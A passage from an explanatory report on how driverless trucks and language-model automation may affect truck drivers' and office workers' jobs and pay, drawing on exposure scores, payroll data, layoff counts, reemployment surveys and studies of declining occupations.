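| West Coast dockworkers | Very strong | Decades | One association bargains for the whole coast | Employers |
| Locomotive firemen | Very strong | 35 years to a final settlement | Mostly large railways | Employers |
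| Pilbara truck drivers | Weak | A few years at each mine | A few very large companies | Employers |
| Ride-hailing drivers | Almost none | About 15% of spending within a few years | Two main platforms | Drivers own most cars, robotaxi companies own the rest |
| American long-haul drivers | Weak | Still unknown | Many small carriers and some large ones | Carriers and owner-operators |

American long-haul trucking most resembles ride-hailing. Few truckers belong to a union, and most carriers run ten trucks or fewer. On the West Coast docks, one association signed for all the employers, so none could undercut the others by refusing to pay into the fund. In trucking, however, a carrier that pays to retrain its drivers has to compete with thousands that don't.

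Owner-operators are the truck drivers most like Uber drivers, because both have their own money in a vehicle. Suppose an owner-operator charges $2.26 a mile, the average cost of running a truck in 2024, and spends $1.26 of it on everything except their own labour. If competition from driverless trucks pushes rates down by 15% and costs stay the same, the owner-operator loses 34 cents a mile, about a third of their income. An employed driver might take a smaller pay cut or lose the job, but wouldn't also have a truck to pay off.

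The comparison is limited because most long-haul drivers are employees, and many work full time, whereas some people drive for Uber only a few hours a week. Truckers are also less likely to get the kind of help that drivers in San Francisco may have had. Uber could reduce its fee, but a small haulier with a thin margin has little profit to give up.

Some parts of trucking are closer to the other cases. Unionised drivers at less-than-truckload and parcel companies could bargain for attrition instead of layoffs and for income guarantees, as the firemen and dockworkers did. Kodiak's sand hauling in the Permian Basin resembles the Australian mines because the trucks use private roads and one customer controls much of the operation.

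The Australian approach would be hard to copy elsewhere in trucking because the mining companies were expanding and could move drivers to other jobs at the same site. A carrier with ten trucks has no control room, and if it loses its freight to a driverless fleet, it has no other jobs to offer. The yard work that displaced drivers might take is also starting to change. Guthrie (July 2026) reported in *Venti expands driverless logistics operations to major U.S. rail yards* that a major North American railway had signed a long-term agreement to bring driverless vehicles into its container terminals.

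## What is AI doing to office workers, and could that change drivers' pay?

Dockworkers, firemen and taxi drivers lost work to machines that took over part of their own jobs. Automation in other jobs can also change a truck driver's pay. If language models do much of the work in offices, companies may produce and ship more goods and need more drivers. Or people who can't find office jobs may become drivers. So far AI seems to have replaced only a little office work, and the clearest losses are among people starting their careers.

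### What exposure scores measure

Many studies of AI and jobs rely on scores that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built from a government database of 19,265 job tasks. Human raters and the model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task gets an E1 if a model like ChatGPT could do this by itself, an E2 if it would need extra software built around the model, and an E0 if neither would be enough. The main score for an occupation is

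**exposure = share of tasks rated E1 + ½ × share of tasks rated E2**

If a truck driver had ten equally important tasks, raters might give an E1 to writing reports, an E2 each to planning routes and logging hours, and an E0 to the other seven, including driving and coupling trailers. The score would be 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. These ratings are invented, but the score matches the average of 0.20 that human raters gave to occupations that normally require a high school diploma. The average for occupations that normally require a bachelor's degree was 0.47.

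Driving would get an E0 however well Aurora's trucks drove, because the raters considered only language models and software built on them. A low score is therefore no evidence that a driver's job is safe from driverless trucks. After allowing for other measures, Eloundou and colleagues found lower scores in occupations more exposed to robots and in those to which Frey and Osborne had given a high probability of automation. Both Eloundou's scores and Frey and Osborne's can be reasonable, since they concern different machines.

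Microsoft's researchers looked at what people actually used AI for. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, took 200,000 American conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024, and matched them to 332 work activities, such as responding to customers. They scored each occupation by adding up, for all its activities,

**w × c × s**

Here *w* is the activity's weight in the occupation, *c* is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the user's task, and *s* is the share in which it showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Activities that rarely came up count as zero. An activity that made up half of a job, with *c* at 90% and *s* at 50%, would add 0.225 to the score.

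| Occupations | Score |
|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 0.41 |
| Computer occupations | 0.29 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.24 |
| Lawyers, judges and related workers | 0.17 |
| Motor vehicle operators | 0.13 |
| Top executives | 0.11 |

Motor vehicle operators include bus, taxi and van drivers. Their score probably reflects paperwork and dealing with customers, since a text chatbot can't drive. Like Eloundou's scores, it doesn't measure the effect of driverless trucks.

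The table is a better guide to which office workers AI affected first than to which it will affect most, because it is based on conversations with a free chatbot in 2024. Models have since become far better, and many can now carry out long assignments by themselves. Lawyers' scores, which are only slightly higher than drivers', therefore seem to be weak evidence against Cowen's prediction about Manhattan lawyers.

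The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has combined both measures with three others to sort occupations into four bands of AI exposure. It cautions in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that a "low" rating doesn't mean an occupation is safe from future technology. Three of the five measures are also based on AI no better than what existed in mid-2023.

### Young workers who aren't getting hired

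The most detailed American evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its payroll records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' scores and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

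Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three groups. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

This gap opened because hiring fell further in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, so the people who lost out were mostly applicants. Firms didn't cause it by dismissing more young people. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations.

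The loss barely affects total employment. The two most exposed groups had 57% of the jobs held by workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022, so a gap of 21 percentage points in those groups equals about 12% of the age group's jobs. Workers of this age make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the loss is at most about 1% of all jobs in the sample. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed group and 6% overall.

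Base pay has not adjusted in the same way. If young people were mainly avoiding office work, as Salman suggests, it should have risen, so weaker demand from employers looks like the better explanation.

The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic may have weakened it, rather than AI. But the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or account for interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude give another reason to suspect AI. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model, but did not show the same pattern in those where people mostly work alongside it.

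Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts this gap to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be hurting the kinds of jobs that graduates do.

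The exposed occupations had also followed a different path before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured AI's effect. AI probably caused part of the gap, but 19% is likely too high an estimate of its effect.

Tomlinson and colleagues cite two studies that found little or no effect on earnings, hours or unemployment, one by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard using Danish data and another by researchers at Anthropic. These findings are compatible with the payroll data, because an average over workers of all ages barely moves when employers hire fewer beginners. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a 2026 study that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in California whose jobs are exposed to AI.

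### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce. Its total for November 2026 was 75,321, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers attributed 20,992 of those cuts, or 28%, to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160% more than a year earlier, while announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41%.

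American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, so the cuts blamed on AI come to less than 1% of the total. Employers also choose which reason to give, and investors may like a plan to use AI better than an admission that sales are weak. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast think an employer that cites AI should specify which work it changes.

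Many of the cuts aren't in offices either. Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce, which includes factory and logistics workers, by 20% to 30% by 2030, largely through automation. But the count of cuts also leaves out jobs that employers never advertised, which account for most of the damage in the payroll data.

Clerical and sales jobs have begun to shrink. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. These occupations have about 10 million jobs in all. Customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople lost the most.

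Medical secretaries, one of the 18 occupations, gained jobs because health care is booming. Employment in the other 17 fell by 1.6%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Medical secretaries do much the same tasks as other secretaries, so demand for what an employer sells can matter more than exposure to AI. Some of the other 17 occupations were shrinking before language models arrived, so AI may have caused only part of the fall.

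Unemployment was still only 4.1% in October 2026 (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). The 2025 rate for managers and professionals was lower, at 2.5%. But the government classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked isn't counted under any occupation, and one who last worked in a café counts as a food service worker. Professional unemployment could therefore stay low even if professions stopped hiring beginners.

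### Why software spreads faster than trucks

An office can start using a language model on the computers it already owns, and when the developer improves the model, every customer can have the new version within days. Aurora can also update its software, but it first has to build the trucks that run it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers use AI, while Aurora had 25 trucks operating in July 2026.

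Offices can adopt AI quickly without cutting jobs quickly, partly because people still have to check the results. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes checking each AI-written contract, 100 contracts take 25 hours, even if the model writes them in seconds. Eloundou and colleagues point out that a model's value to lawyers depends on whether they can trust it without checking the original documents. A lawyer or accountant who signs the work also remains liable for mistakes. Clerks' jobs are less protected in this way, because few clerical tasks legally need a particular person's signature.

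Employers also have to reorganise. Suppose a task takes up 40% of a clerk's day, and AI cuts that time by 80%, which saves the clerk 32% of the day. An office with 25 clerks could then do the same work with 17, but an office with one clerk still needs one.

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, expects such changes to come in jumps. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, it argues that automating one task can make automating the next more worthwhile, so a firm may bring in several tools together. Employment might then hardly change for years before falling suddenly.

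BLS assumes a slower process. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, it says it adjusts its job forecasts for AI only where the evidence is convincing, partly because employers have usually taken time to work out how to use new technology. They may adopt AI faster, since they can buy it by subscription and it improves every few months.

Cheaper services can also attract more customers. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over a central part of bank tellers' work. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose.

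Growth in demand as prices fall may protect office workers better than truckers. Suppose labour makes up 80% of the price of a service and AI does 40% of that labour for almost nothing. If the firm passes on the saving, the price falls by 32%. Under the formula used earlier for freight, human hours hold steady if the elasticity of demand is about 1.3, meaning that a 1% price cut brings about 1.3% more business. Long-haul trucking needed an elasticity of 4.8, even on optimistic assumptions. Driverless trucks would replace a larger share of the human work but lower the price by less, because the haulier still has to pay for the truck, the fuel and the driving system.

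An elasticity of 1.3 seems possible for software or legal advice, which many people would buy more of at a lower price. It seems unlikely for payroll processing, since a company with 50 employees needs only 50 payslips a month.

### A load that needs an office and a driver

Suppose that moving a load takes an hour of office work and an hour of driving, and that clerks and drivers each earn $30 an hour. There are 100 of each, so they move 100 loads an hour, and customers pay $60 a load. To keep things simple, the truck and fuel are free.

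Now suppose software does the office work at no cost. Hauliers still can't move any extra loads, because every load needs a driver, so driving becomes the bottleneck. If nobody else can drive and customers still pay $60, hauliers compete for the 100 drivers until drivers' pay doubles to $60.

But the 100 clerks need work. If they all become drivers, hauliers can move 200 loads an hour. If customers still spend $6,000 an hour in total, each load brings in $30, and the original drivers earn $30 again, as they did before the software arrived. If some customers have lost office jobs and have less to spend, total spending might fall by a fifth, which would cut drivers' pay to $24.

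In real trucking, office work is a small part of the cost. If it cost 10 cents a mile (an invented figure) and all of that money went to drivers instead, they would gain at most 10% to 14%, since a driver costs the haulier between 70 cents and $1.00 a mile. A larger gain would have to come from the rest of the economy growing and shipping more goods.

### If machines did all remote work

The research group Epoch AI estimated how much the economy would grow if machines did every task that people can do remotely, which it put at about 34% of all tasks. The result depends on how easily remote work can replace in-person work (the elasticity of substitution). Epoch AI estimated this from the pandemic, when many people suddenly had to do in-person tasks online.

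If the supply of remote work grows a thousandfold and the elasticity is 10, output grows about 300-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, which means that the two kinds of work mostly need each other, output grows by only about 50%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the calculation is

**output = 1 ÷ (0.34/R + 0.66/P)**

*R* is the amount of remote work, done by people or machines, and *P* is the amount of in-person work. Both start at 1. In this model, pay for in-person work is proportional to (output/*P*)². If all remote workers moved to in-person work, *P* would rise to about 1.52.

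| Remote work after automation | In-person pay if nobody moves | In-person pay if all remote workers move |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | No change | 28% lower |
| Twice as much | 45% higher | 19% higher |
| Ten times as much | 108% higher | 98% higher |
| A thousand times as much | 129% higher | 129% higher |

The two arguments about drivers' pay therefore apply to different kinds of AI. If AI replaces office workers without getting much more done, they move into other jobs and pay there falls. If AI greatly increases the amount of office work done, in-person work becomes so valuable that even a large number of new workers hardly lowers its pay. If all office workers move to in-person jobs, pay there rises once the amount of remote work done has grown by more than 52%, because it has then grown faster than the in-person workforce.

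The model leaves out trucks, warehouses and roads, which new drivers would have to share with current ones until someone built more. It also treats all in-person work alike, but producing more legal advice doesn't create more goods to haul, and a richer country might spend its money on nurses and builders instead of freight.

### Would drivers get the gain?

Truck drivers would gain only if AI led companies to ship a lot more and other people were slow to take up driving. Machines would also have to remain unable to drive the trucks, or be expensive to use.

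That last condition is already weakening on some motorways. On the 1,000-mile lane from Fort Worth to Phoenix, a haulier would save money by switching to driverless trucks once a driver cost more than about 90 cents a mile, given Aurora's fee of 85 cents a mile and the handover and truck costs assumed earlier. If the truck could go from gate to gate, the threshold would be about 76 cents. Once Aurora has plenty of trucks, long-haul drivers on such lanes couldn't keep a pay rise that took their cost above the threshold. Local drivers' pay has no such limit until driverless trucks can do their routes.

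Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reaches a similar conclusion for the whole economy (2025). In his model of AI that can do all useful work, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, and wages tend towards the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. A bottleneck can raise pay for years before that happens. EIG adds that pay is hard to predict once full automation becomes a credible threat, because the worker's remaining task may become more valuable to the firm just as the firm gets a better alternative to the worker.

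Trucking would become crowded only if large numbers of people lost office jobs, or failed to get them, and then chose trucking. If 1% of America's 16.4 million clerical workers became heavy truck drivers, they would add 8% to the number of drivers. Pay would then fall by about 4%, assuming employers and drivers respond to pay as strongly as in the earlier example of displaced long-haul drivers.

Few middle-aged clerks are likely to become truck drivers, because the job requires a commercial licence, heavy lifting and nights away from home. A 22-year-old who can't find a first office job is a more likely recruit.

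Drivers who stay in the job could have a similar effect. About 230,000 people leave heavy truck driving each year, many for other work. If AI made office jobs scarce enough that a fifth of those leavers stayed, there would be 46,000 more drivers after one year and 138,000 more after three, which is nearly 7% of the workforce.

Drivers could also lose work if office workers' incomes fell, because office workers buy much of what trucks carry. But cheaper services would leave customers with more to spend, and AI companies would earn more. Freight would fall only if those customers and companies spent less of the money on goods or construction than the office workers had.

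The payroll data allow an early test of crowding. If many young people who couldn't get office jobs were moving into occupations less exposed to AI, employment in those occupations should be growing fastest among the young. Between late 2022 and June 2026 it grew by 5% to 16%, depending on the age group, with no clear pattern by age. Trucking was short of drivers in 2026, so any newcomers from office work were too few to hold pay down.

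## Who recovers better after losing a job?

Driverless trucks have displaced hardly any drivers so far, and AI has not been displacing office workers long enough for anyone to know how well they recover. The best available evidence is about people who lost similar jobs for ordinary reasons, such as a company closing or cutting staff.

Every two years the US government surveys a national sample of households about job losses. The latest results, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), cover 3.3 million people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years with the same employer. By January 2026, 66.1% of them had a job again. This reemployment rate was 65.3% both for managers and professionals and for production, transport and material-moving workers, and 69.2% for sales and office workers. The Bureau considers these rates little different from each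 other.

### Still looking, or no longer looking

The broad groups hide some differences. Salespeople raised the rate for sales and office workers, since 77.3% of them had a job again, compared with 63.9% of clerical workers. The figures for transport workers without production workers also look different once they include the people who didn't find a job:

| Lost job | Working again | Looking for work | Out of the labour force |
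|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and professionals | 65.3% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Clerical workers | 63.9% | 29.5% | 6.7% |
| Transport and material-moving workers | 65.4% | 12.7% | 22.0% |

Transport workers were more than three times as likely as clerks to be out of the labour force, meaning neither working nor looking for work. Among those still in the labour force, 84% of transport workers had a job, compared with 76% of managers and professionals and 68% of clerks. This could mean that transport jobs are easy to find, or that the transport workers with the worst prospects stopped looking.

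Age probably explains part of it, because truck drivers are fairly old. Across all occupations, 72.9% of displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had a job again, but only 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64, and nearly half of those over 65 had left the labour force. A driver who loses a job at 64 and retires a year early counts as out of the labour force, as does one who stops looking for work at 57, but the first has lost little and the second may have lost eight years of pay.

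Two years earlier, transport workers seemed to recover much better than professionals. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job and employment status* (2024), 78.7% of transport workers had a job again and 6.4% had left the labour force. Among managers and professionals, 63.1% had a job again, close to the latest figure.

Small samples make the transport figures unstable. The survey covers about 60,000 of America's roughly 130 million households, so each household represents about 2,200. The estimate of 213,000 displaced transport workers in the 2026 results is therefore based on only about 100 people, and the previous estimate of 144,000 on about 65. With 100 people, the margin of error on the reemployment rate is nearly 8 percentage points either way, even before allowing for households that didn't answer. The Bureau, however, reports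 the rise in the share who left the labour force as a real change.

The results also include 4.1 million people who had been in their jobs for less than three years. With them included, the reemployment rate is 71.3% for managers and professionals, 65.8% for clerks and 58.3% for transport workers. This implies that among the people with less than three years in the job, about 78% of managers and professionals had found work again, but only about 54% of transport workers. The transport figure is based on only about 175 people, but the gap is probably too wide to be due to chance. The gap matters for trucking because turnover at the large long-haul carriers is so high that many of their drivers have been there for less than three years.

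Truck drivers are only part of the transport group, which also includes warehouse labourers, forklift operators and bus drivers. Many of those who lost a job after a short time were probably in casual warehouse work. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, so it misses owner-operators, who might still owe money on a truck after losing their income.

A bigger problem is that these were ordinary layoffs. A driver who lost a job in 2024 could apply to another haulier, and a payroll clerk to another payroll office. If machines were replacing drivers or clerks everywhere, those employers would be cutting staff too.

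Finding a new job doesn't always restore a worker's pay. Of the people who went from one full-time job to another and reported their earnings, 49% were earning at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. More than a quarter were earning at least 20% less. In transport and utilities, about two-thirds were earning at least as much as before, but that estimate is based on roughly 25 people.

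### Measuring how well workers could cope

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) uses what helped displaced workers in the past to build an index of adaptive capacity for 356 occupations, which cover about 96% of American workers. Manning also worked on Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

The index scores each occupation on four components. The first is the typical worker's savings, measured as total wealth excluding homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt. The second is how closely the occupation's skills match those of other jobs. The third is the density of jobs where its workers live. The fourth is the share of its workers aged 55 or over, and a higher share lowers the score.

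Manning and Aguirre calculate the second component, skill transferability, as

**T = Σ [E × S × (1 + g)] ÷ Σ [E × (1 + g)]**

The sums run over the occupations a worker might move to. For each one, *E* is the number of people in it, *S* is how similar its skills and activities are to those of the worker's present job, and *g* is its projected growth over ten years.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a truck driver could move into only two occupations. Bus driving has 200,000 jobs, a similarity of 0.9 and a projected decline of 10%, while nursing has 800,000 jobs, a similarity of 0.4 and projected growth of 10%. Weighting each similarity by projected jobs gives the driver a transferability of (162,000 + 352,000) ÷ (180,000 + 880,000), or about 0.48. This is much closer to nursing's similarity than to bus driving's, because a small, shrinking occupation can't absorb many people, however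 well it suits them.

Manning and Aguirre combine the four components by measuring how far each occupation is from the average on each one, weighting them equally and ranking the results. A score of 0.75 means the average worker in an occupation is better placed than 75% of American workers.

Managers and professionals average 0.73 and administrative support workers 0.36. The differences between individual occupations are wider:

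| Occupation | Adaptive capacity |
|---|---|
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.99 |
| Web developers | 0.97 |
| Medical secretaries | 0.23 |
| General office clerks | 0.22 |
| Payroll clerks | 0.15 |
| Other secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.14 |

All of these occupations are in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI. Of the 37.1 million people in that quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity and 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. Women make up about 86% of the 6.1 million, as Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. The 6.1 million estimate depends heavily on the method. In another version of the study, with 300 occupations, Manning and Aguirre estimate 3.3 million.

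The study charts truck drivers' score without giving the number, but some of the components probably lower it. About 31% of drivers are 55 or older. Their work is also most concentrated in thinly populated states such as Wyoming and Nebraska, according to Wang, Mack and colleagues in *Assessing Alternative Occupations for Truck Drivers*. Drivers therefore probably score below the average worker. It's less clear whether they score below clerks, who earn less but more often live in cities.

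Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but didn't noticeably raise their pay in the next job. Savings therefore seem to protect a family's standard of living more than its future income. Age affects whether people find work at all. In one study of mass layoffs, workers aged 51 to 65 were still less likely to have a job four years later, while those under 50 had almost fully recovered.

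### What the index could miss

In *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, a comment on an earlier draft, Northwestern University finance professor Papanikolaou (2025) objected that exposure to AI is not the same as losing a job. He also argued that what happens to an occupation can differ from what happens to the people in it. For example, a customer service agent can leave a shrinking occupation for a better one, while someone in a growing occupation can lose out because employers want skills that only newcomers have.

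Papanikolaou bases the second point on research in which he and three colleagues matched patents to the earnings of individual Americans between 1980 and 2010. Labour-saving technologies reduced the earnings of existing workers, with or without a degree. Even technologies that raised demand for an occupation slightly lowered the earnings of people already in it, while new entrants earned more. These losses were especially large among older workers and those who earned more than others in the same occupation and industry. He suggests their higher pay came from skills they couldn't easily use elsewhere.

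This is a reason to doubt that a senior financial analyst is as secure as a score of 0.99 suggests. Her savings would help, but her salary may reflect years spent mastering methods that AI makes less valuable. So far, the payroll data on AI show the opposite pattern, with young workers faring worse than experienced ones. That could change if AI becomes good enough to replace experience as well.

Papanikolaou also criticised the index for leaving housing out of its measure of wealth, since many families hold their savings in their homes. A driver who owns a house in Nebraska could therefore have more to fall back on than the index shows, although selling the house takes time and may mean moving. The index also leaves out vehicles, which seems easier to defend because an owner-operator's truck would lose value just when the owner needed the money.

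He would also prefer to weight the four components by how much each one helps displaced workers. Equal weights could be misleading for long-haul drivers, who can live far from their employer. Living in a sparsely populated county matters less while they have driving jobs, but may matter a lot if they have to find a local job.

Manning and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that most of the evidence behind the index comes from layoffs in particular places, so it works best when one person loses a job and related occupations are stable. If AI affected many related office jobs at once, the number of jobs available could matter more than anyone's savings or skills. Similarly, a truck driver's skills transfer well to driving a taxi, but that doesn't help much if Waymo is replacing taxi drivers in the same city.

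### Do people with degrees lose more?

Studies disagree on whether more educated workers recover better after losing a job. According to Manning and Aguirre's summary of the research, Braga found in 2018 that displacement cut wages by 20% for people with a bachelor's degree but only 3% for people who hadn't finished high school. Athey and colleagues, using Swedish data, found in 2024 that more educated workers had smaller losses.

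Both could be right if they measured different things. Braga's figures are for wages, while Athey and colleagues studied earnings, which also fall when someone has no job. Suppose, using Braga's wage cuts and invented periods without work, that a graduate takes three months to find a job and someone without a high school diploma takes twelve:

| | Graduate | Worker without a diploma |
|---|---|---|
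| Time without work | 3 months | 12 months |
| Wage cut in the new job | 20% | 3% |
| Earnings lost over two years | 30% | 52% |
| Earnings lost over ten years | 22% | 13% |

The worker without a diploma loses a larger share of earnings at first, but the graduate's losses from a lower wage add up. After about four and a half years, both have lost the same share, and from then on the graduate has lost more. Differences between the American and Swedish job markets could also explain some of the disagreement.

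Braga attributes graduates' larger wage losses to training that is useful only at their old employer. An analyst who moves to another bank can lose much of the value of knowing the old bank's systems and clients. Truck drivers have less such knowledge to lose, because they earn little extra for staying with the same company. A driver who switches hauliers after an ordinary layoff can probably get similar pay.

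That advantage depends on other hauliers still needing drivers. A driver's most valuable skills are specific to the occupation rather than the employer, so they keep their value if one company closes but lose it if driving is automated. Braga's figures of 20% and 3% may therefore be of little use in estimating what drivers would lose to driverless trucks. AI could also devalue skills that every bank used to pay analysts for.

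Percentages also give only part of the comparison. A 20% pay cut costs someone earning $100,000 a year $20,000, while a 3% cut costs someone earning $35,000 about $1,000. But the lower earner can still face more hardship if they have less in savings. They might already have borrowed money to get through a year without work, while the higher earner might stop saving for retirement.

Some evidence also bears on the loss of status that Cowen emphasises. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which education reduced symptoms of depression after a job loss but a more prestigious occupation increased them. So a lawyer could have better prospects of finding work than a driver and still take the loss harder.

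### Where drivers go when they leave

American drivers already leave trucking for many other kinds of work. The next table shows the occupations that male truck drivers most often moved into from one year to the next, based on household survey data for 2003 to 2017. For-hire carriers do more of the long-haul work.

| Next occupation | From for-hire carriers | From companies' in-house fleets |
|---|---|---|
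| Other transport and material moving | 18.6% | 18.0% |
| Management | 16.1% | 6.5% |
| Office and administrative support | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Construction and extraction | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| Service work | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| Sales | 6.5% | 12.0% |

More than half of the drivers who left for-hire driving stayed in transport and warehousing. Many became freight handlers, dispatchers, supervisors or mechanics. These jobs use what drivers know, but some of them would disappear along with the driving jobs. Dispatchers lose their jobs when a haulier goes out of business, and software can already do part of their work.

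About one in seven drivers who left driving went into clerical work. Fewer could make that move if AI kept shrinking clerical employment, so office automation could hurt drivers even if no office workers applied for driving jobs.

These figures probably overstate how well displaced drivers would do, because most of the men they cover chose to leave. Someone who leaves to become a manager usually has the job lined up, while a driver whose employer has just closed may have to take whatever is available.

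Wang and colleagues looked for jobs that displaced heavy truck drivers could take without much retraining. They compared occupations by skills, activities and other features, and found 25 candidates, nearly all of which require at most a year of preparation. Most of these jobs pay less than truck driving. Locomotive engineers and crane operators earn more in most states, but neither occupation employs many people.

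A trucker who moves to another driving job could take a pay cut. In 2020 the median heavy truck driver earned $47,130 a year. Bus drivers earned slightly less, at $45,900. Light-truck drivers earned 21% less than heavy truck drivers, at $37,050, and drivers of other passenger vehicles, such as taxis, earned 31% less, at $32,320.

Whether there are enough alternative jobs depends on which ones count as suitable. Under Wang and colleagues' stricter method, 27 of the 48 mainland states have enough if automation displaces 10% of heavy truck drivers, but only five do at 20%, and none beyond 35%. Under their looser method, 30 states have enough even when half of all drivers lose their jobs.

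Even the stricter figures overstate drivers' options, because they include filled jobs as well as vacant ones, and nearly all are filled. If a state has 10,000 suitable jobs and a tenth become vacant each year (an invented rate), displaced drivers can compete with other applicants for about 1,000 a year. Growth in those occupations would add some openings, but several are shrinking.

New York passes the looser test largely because it has so many jobs driving passenger vehicles. Wang and colleagues kept those jobs on their list partly because they expected driverless trucks to arrive before driverless passenger cars, but driverless taxis came first and have spread much further.

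Manning and Aguirre cite research finding that displaced workers who moved to jobs requiring more skill were, within seven years, earning as much as if they had never lost their jobs, while those who moved to jobs requiring less skill never caught up. A long-haul driver who becomes a crane operator may eventually recover fully, but one who starts delivering parcels probably won't.

### When a whole occupation declines

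Layoff studies follow people who have lost a job, while studies of declining occupations follow everyone who was in the occupation before it shrank. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) compared Swedes whose occupations later declined with similar workers whose occupations didn't. The decline reduced average total earnings from 1986 to 2013 by no more than 2% to 5%. The affected workers earned less while employed and spent more time unemployed or retraining.

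The results from two other countries are similar. In *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States*, Barth, Hoen and colleagues followed more than 2.4 million Americans from 2000 to 2020. Those who started in an occupation that shrank by at least a quarter earned about 5% less in total than other people. They worked slightly more, so the loss came entirely from lower pay. In *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in Norway*, the same researchers found a loss of 4.7% between 2007 and 2024.

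A loss of five per cent of pay over 20 years adds up to a full year's pay, or about $58,600 for the median heavy truck driver. That is serious but far from ruinous, and smaller than the losses researchers usually find among laid-off workers.

The main reason is that these studies average over everyone in the occupation, including people who kept their jobs or left for better ones, so they estimate something close to the expected loss defined at the start. A modest average can include some very large losses. In a hypothetical case where one worker in five loses 20% of total earnings and the others lose 1.25%, the average loss is 5%.

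Gradual decline also helps because it gives people time to retire or find another job and lets employers hire fewer newcomers, according to a 2019 version of the Swedish study quoted by Job Market Monitor (2019). Local economies suffer less than when a large plant closes. But the researchers warn that future declines could do more damage, partly because the ones they studied were fairly gradual.

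Telephone operators faced a more sudden change. Theirs was among the most common jobs for American women until automatic exchanges replaced them. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that operators who lost their jobs were far more likely than similar women never to work again or to end up in lower-paid jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *See which jobs are most threatened by AI* (2026) reports that within years, younger women found openings in secretarial and restaurant work. The next generation's fairly good prospects did not make up for the operators' losses.

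The slow spread of driverless trucks would probably produce losses more like those in Sweden. If production of these trucks doubled every year and drivers lost their jobs faster than they normally leave them, the telephone operators would be a better comparison. Companies can adopt office software much faster than they can replace trucks, so clerks may have less time to adjust.

Some evidence suggests that clerks are already having trouble moving up. In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues studied Americans who changed occupation between 2018 and 2024, looking only at occupations highly exposed to AI. Of those who left a declining occupation, 38% went to another declining one. About 30% of that group entered an occupation that paid at least 5% more than their old one, compared with 43% of those who moved from a declining occupation to a growing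 one.

Of these workers, 38% moved to a declining occupation and about 28% to a growing one. The study's headline figure, that they are 5.2 times more likely to enter a declining occupation than a growing one, is easy to misread because it compares their odds with those of people leaving stable occupations.

A companion study, *Trapped in Declining Occupations* (Song, Brand and colleagues, 2026), covers declining occupations more generally and finds that nearly 60% of movers fell in pay rank. Neither result shows what would happen to truck drivers, because the first study leaves out occupations with little exposure to AI and heavy truck driving is not yet projected to shrink.

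### A driver, a clerk and an analyst

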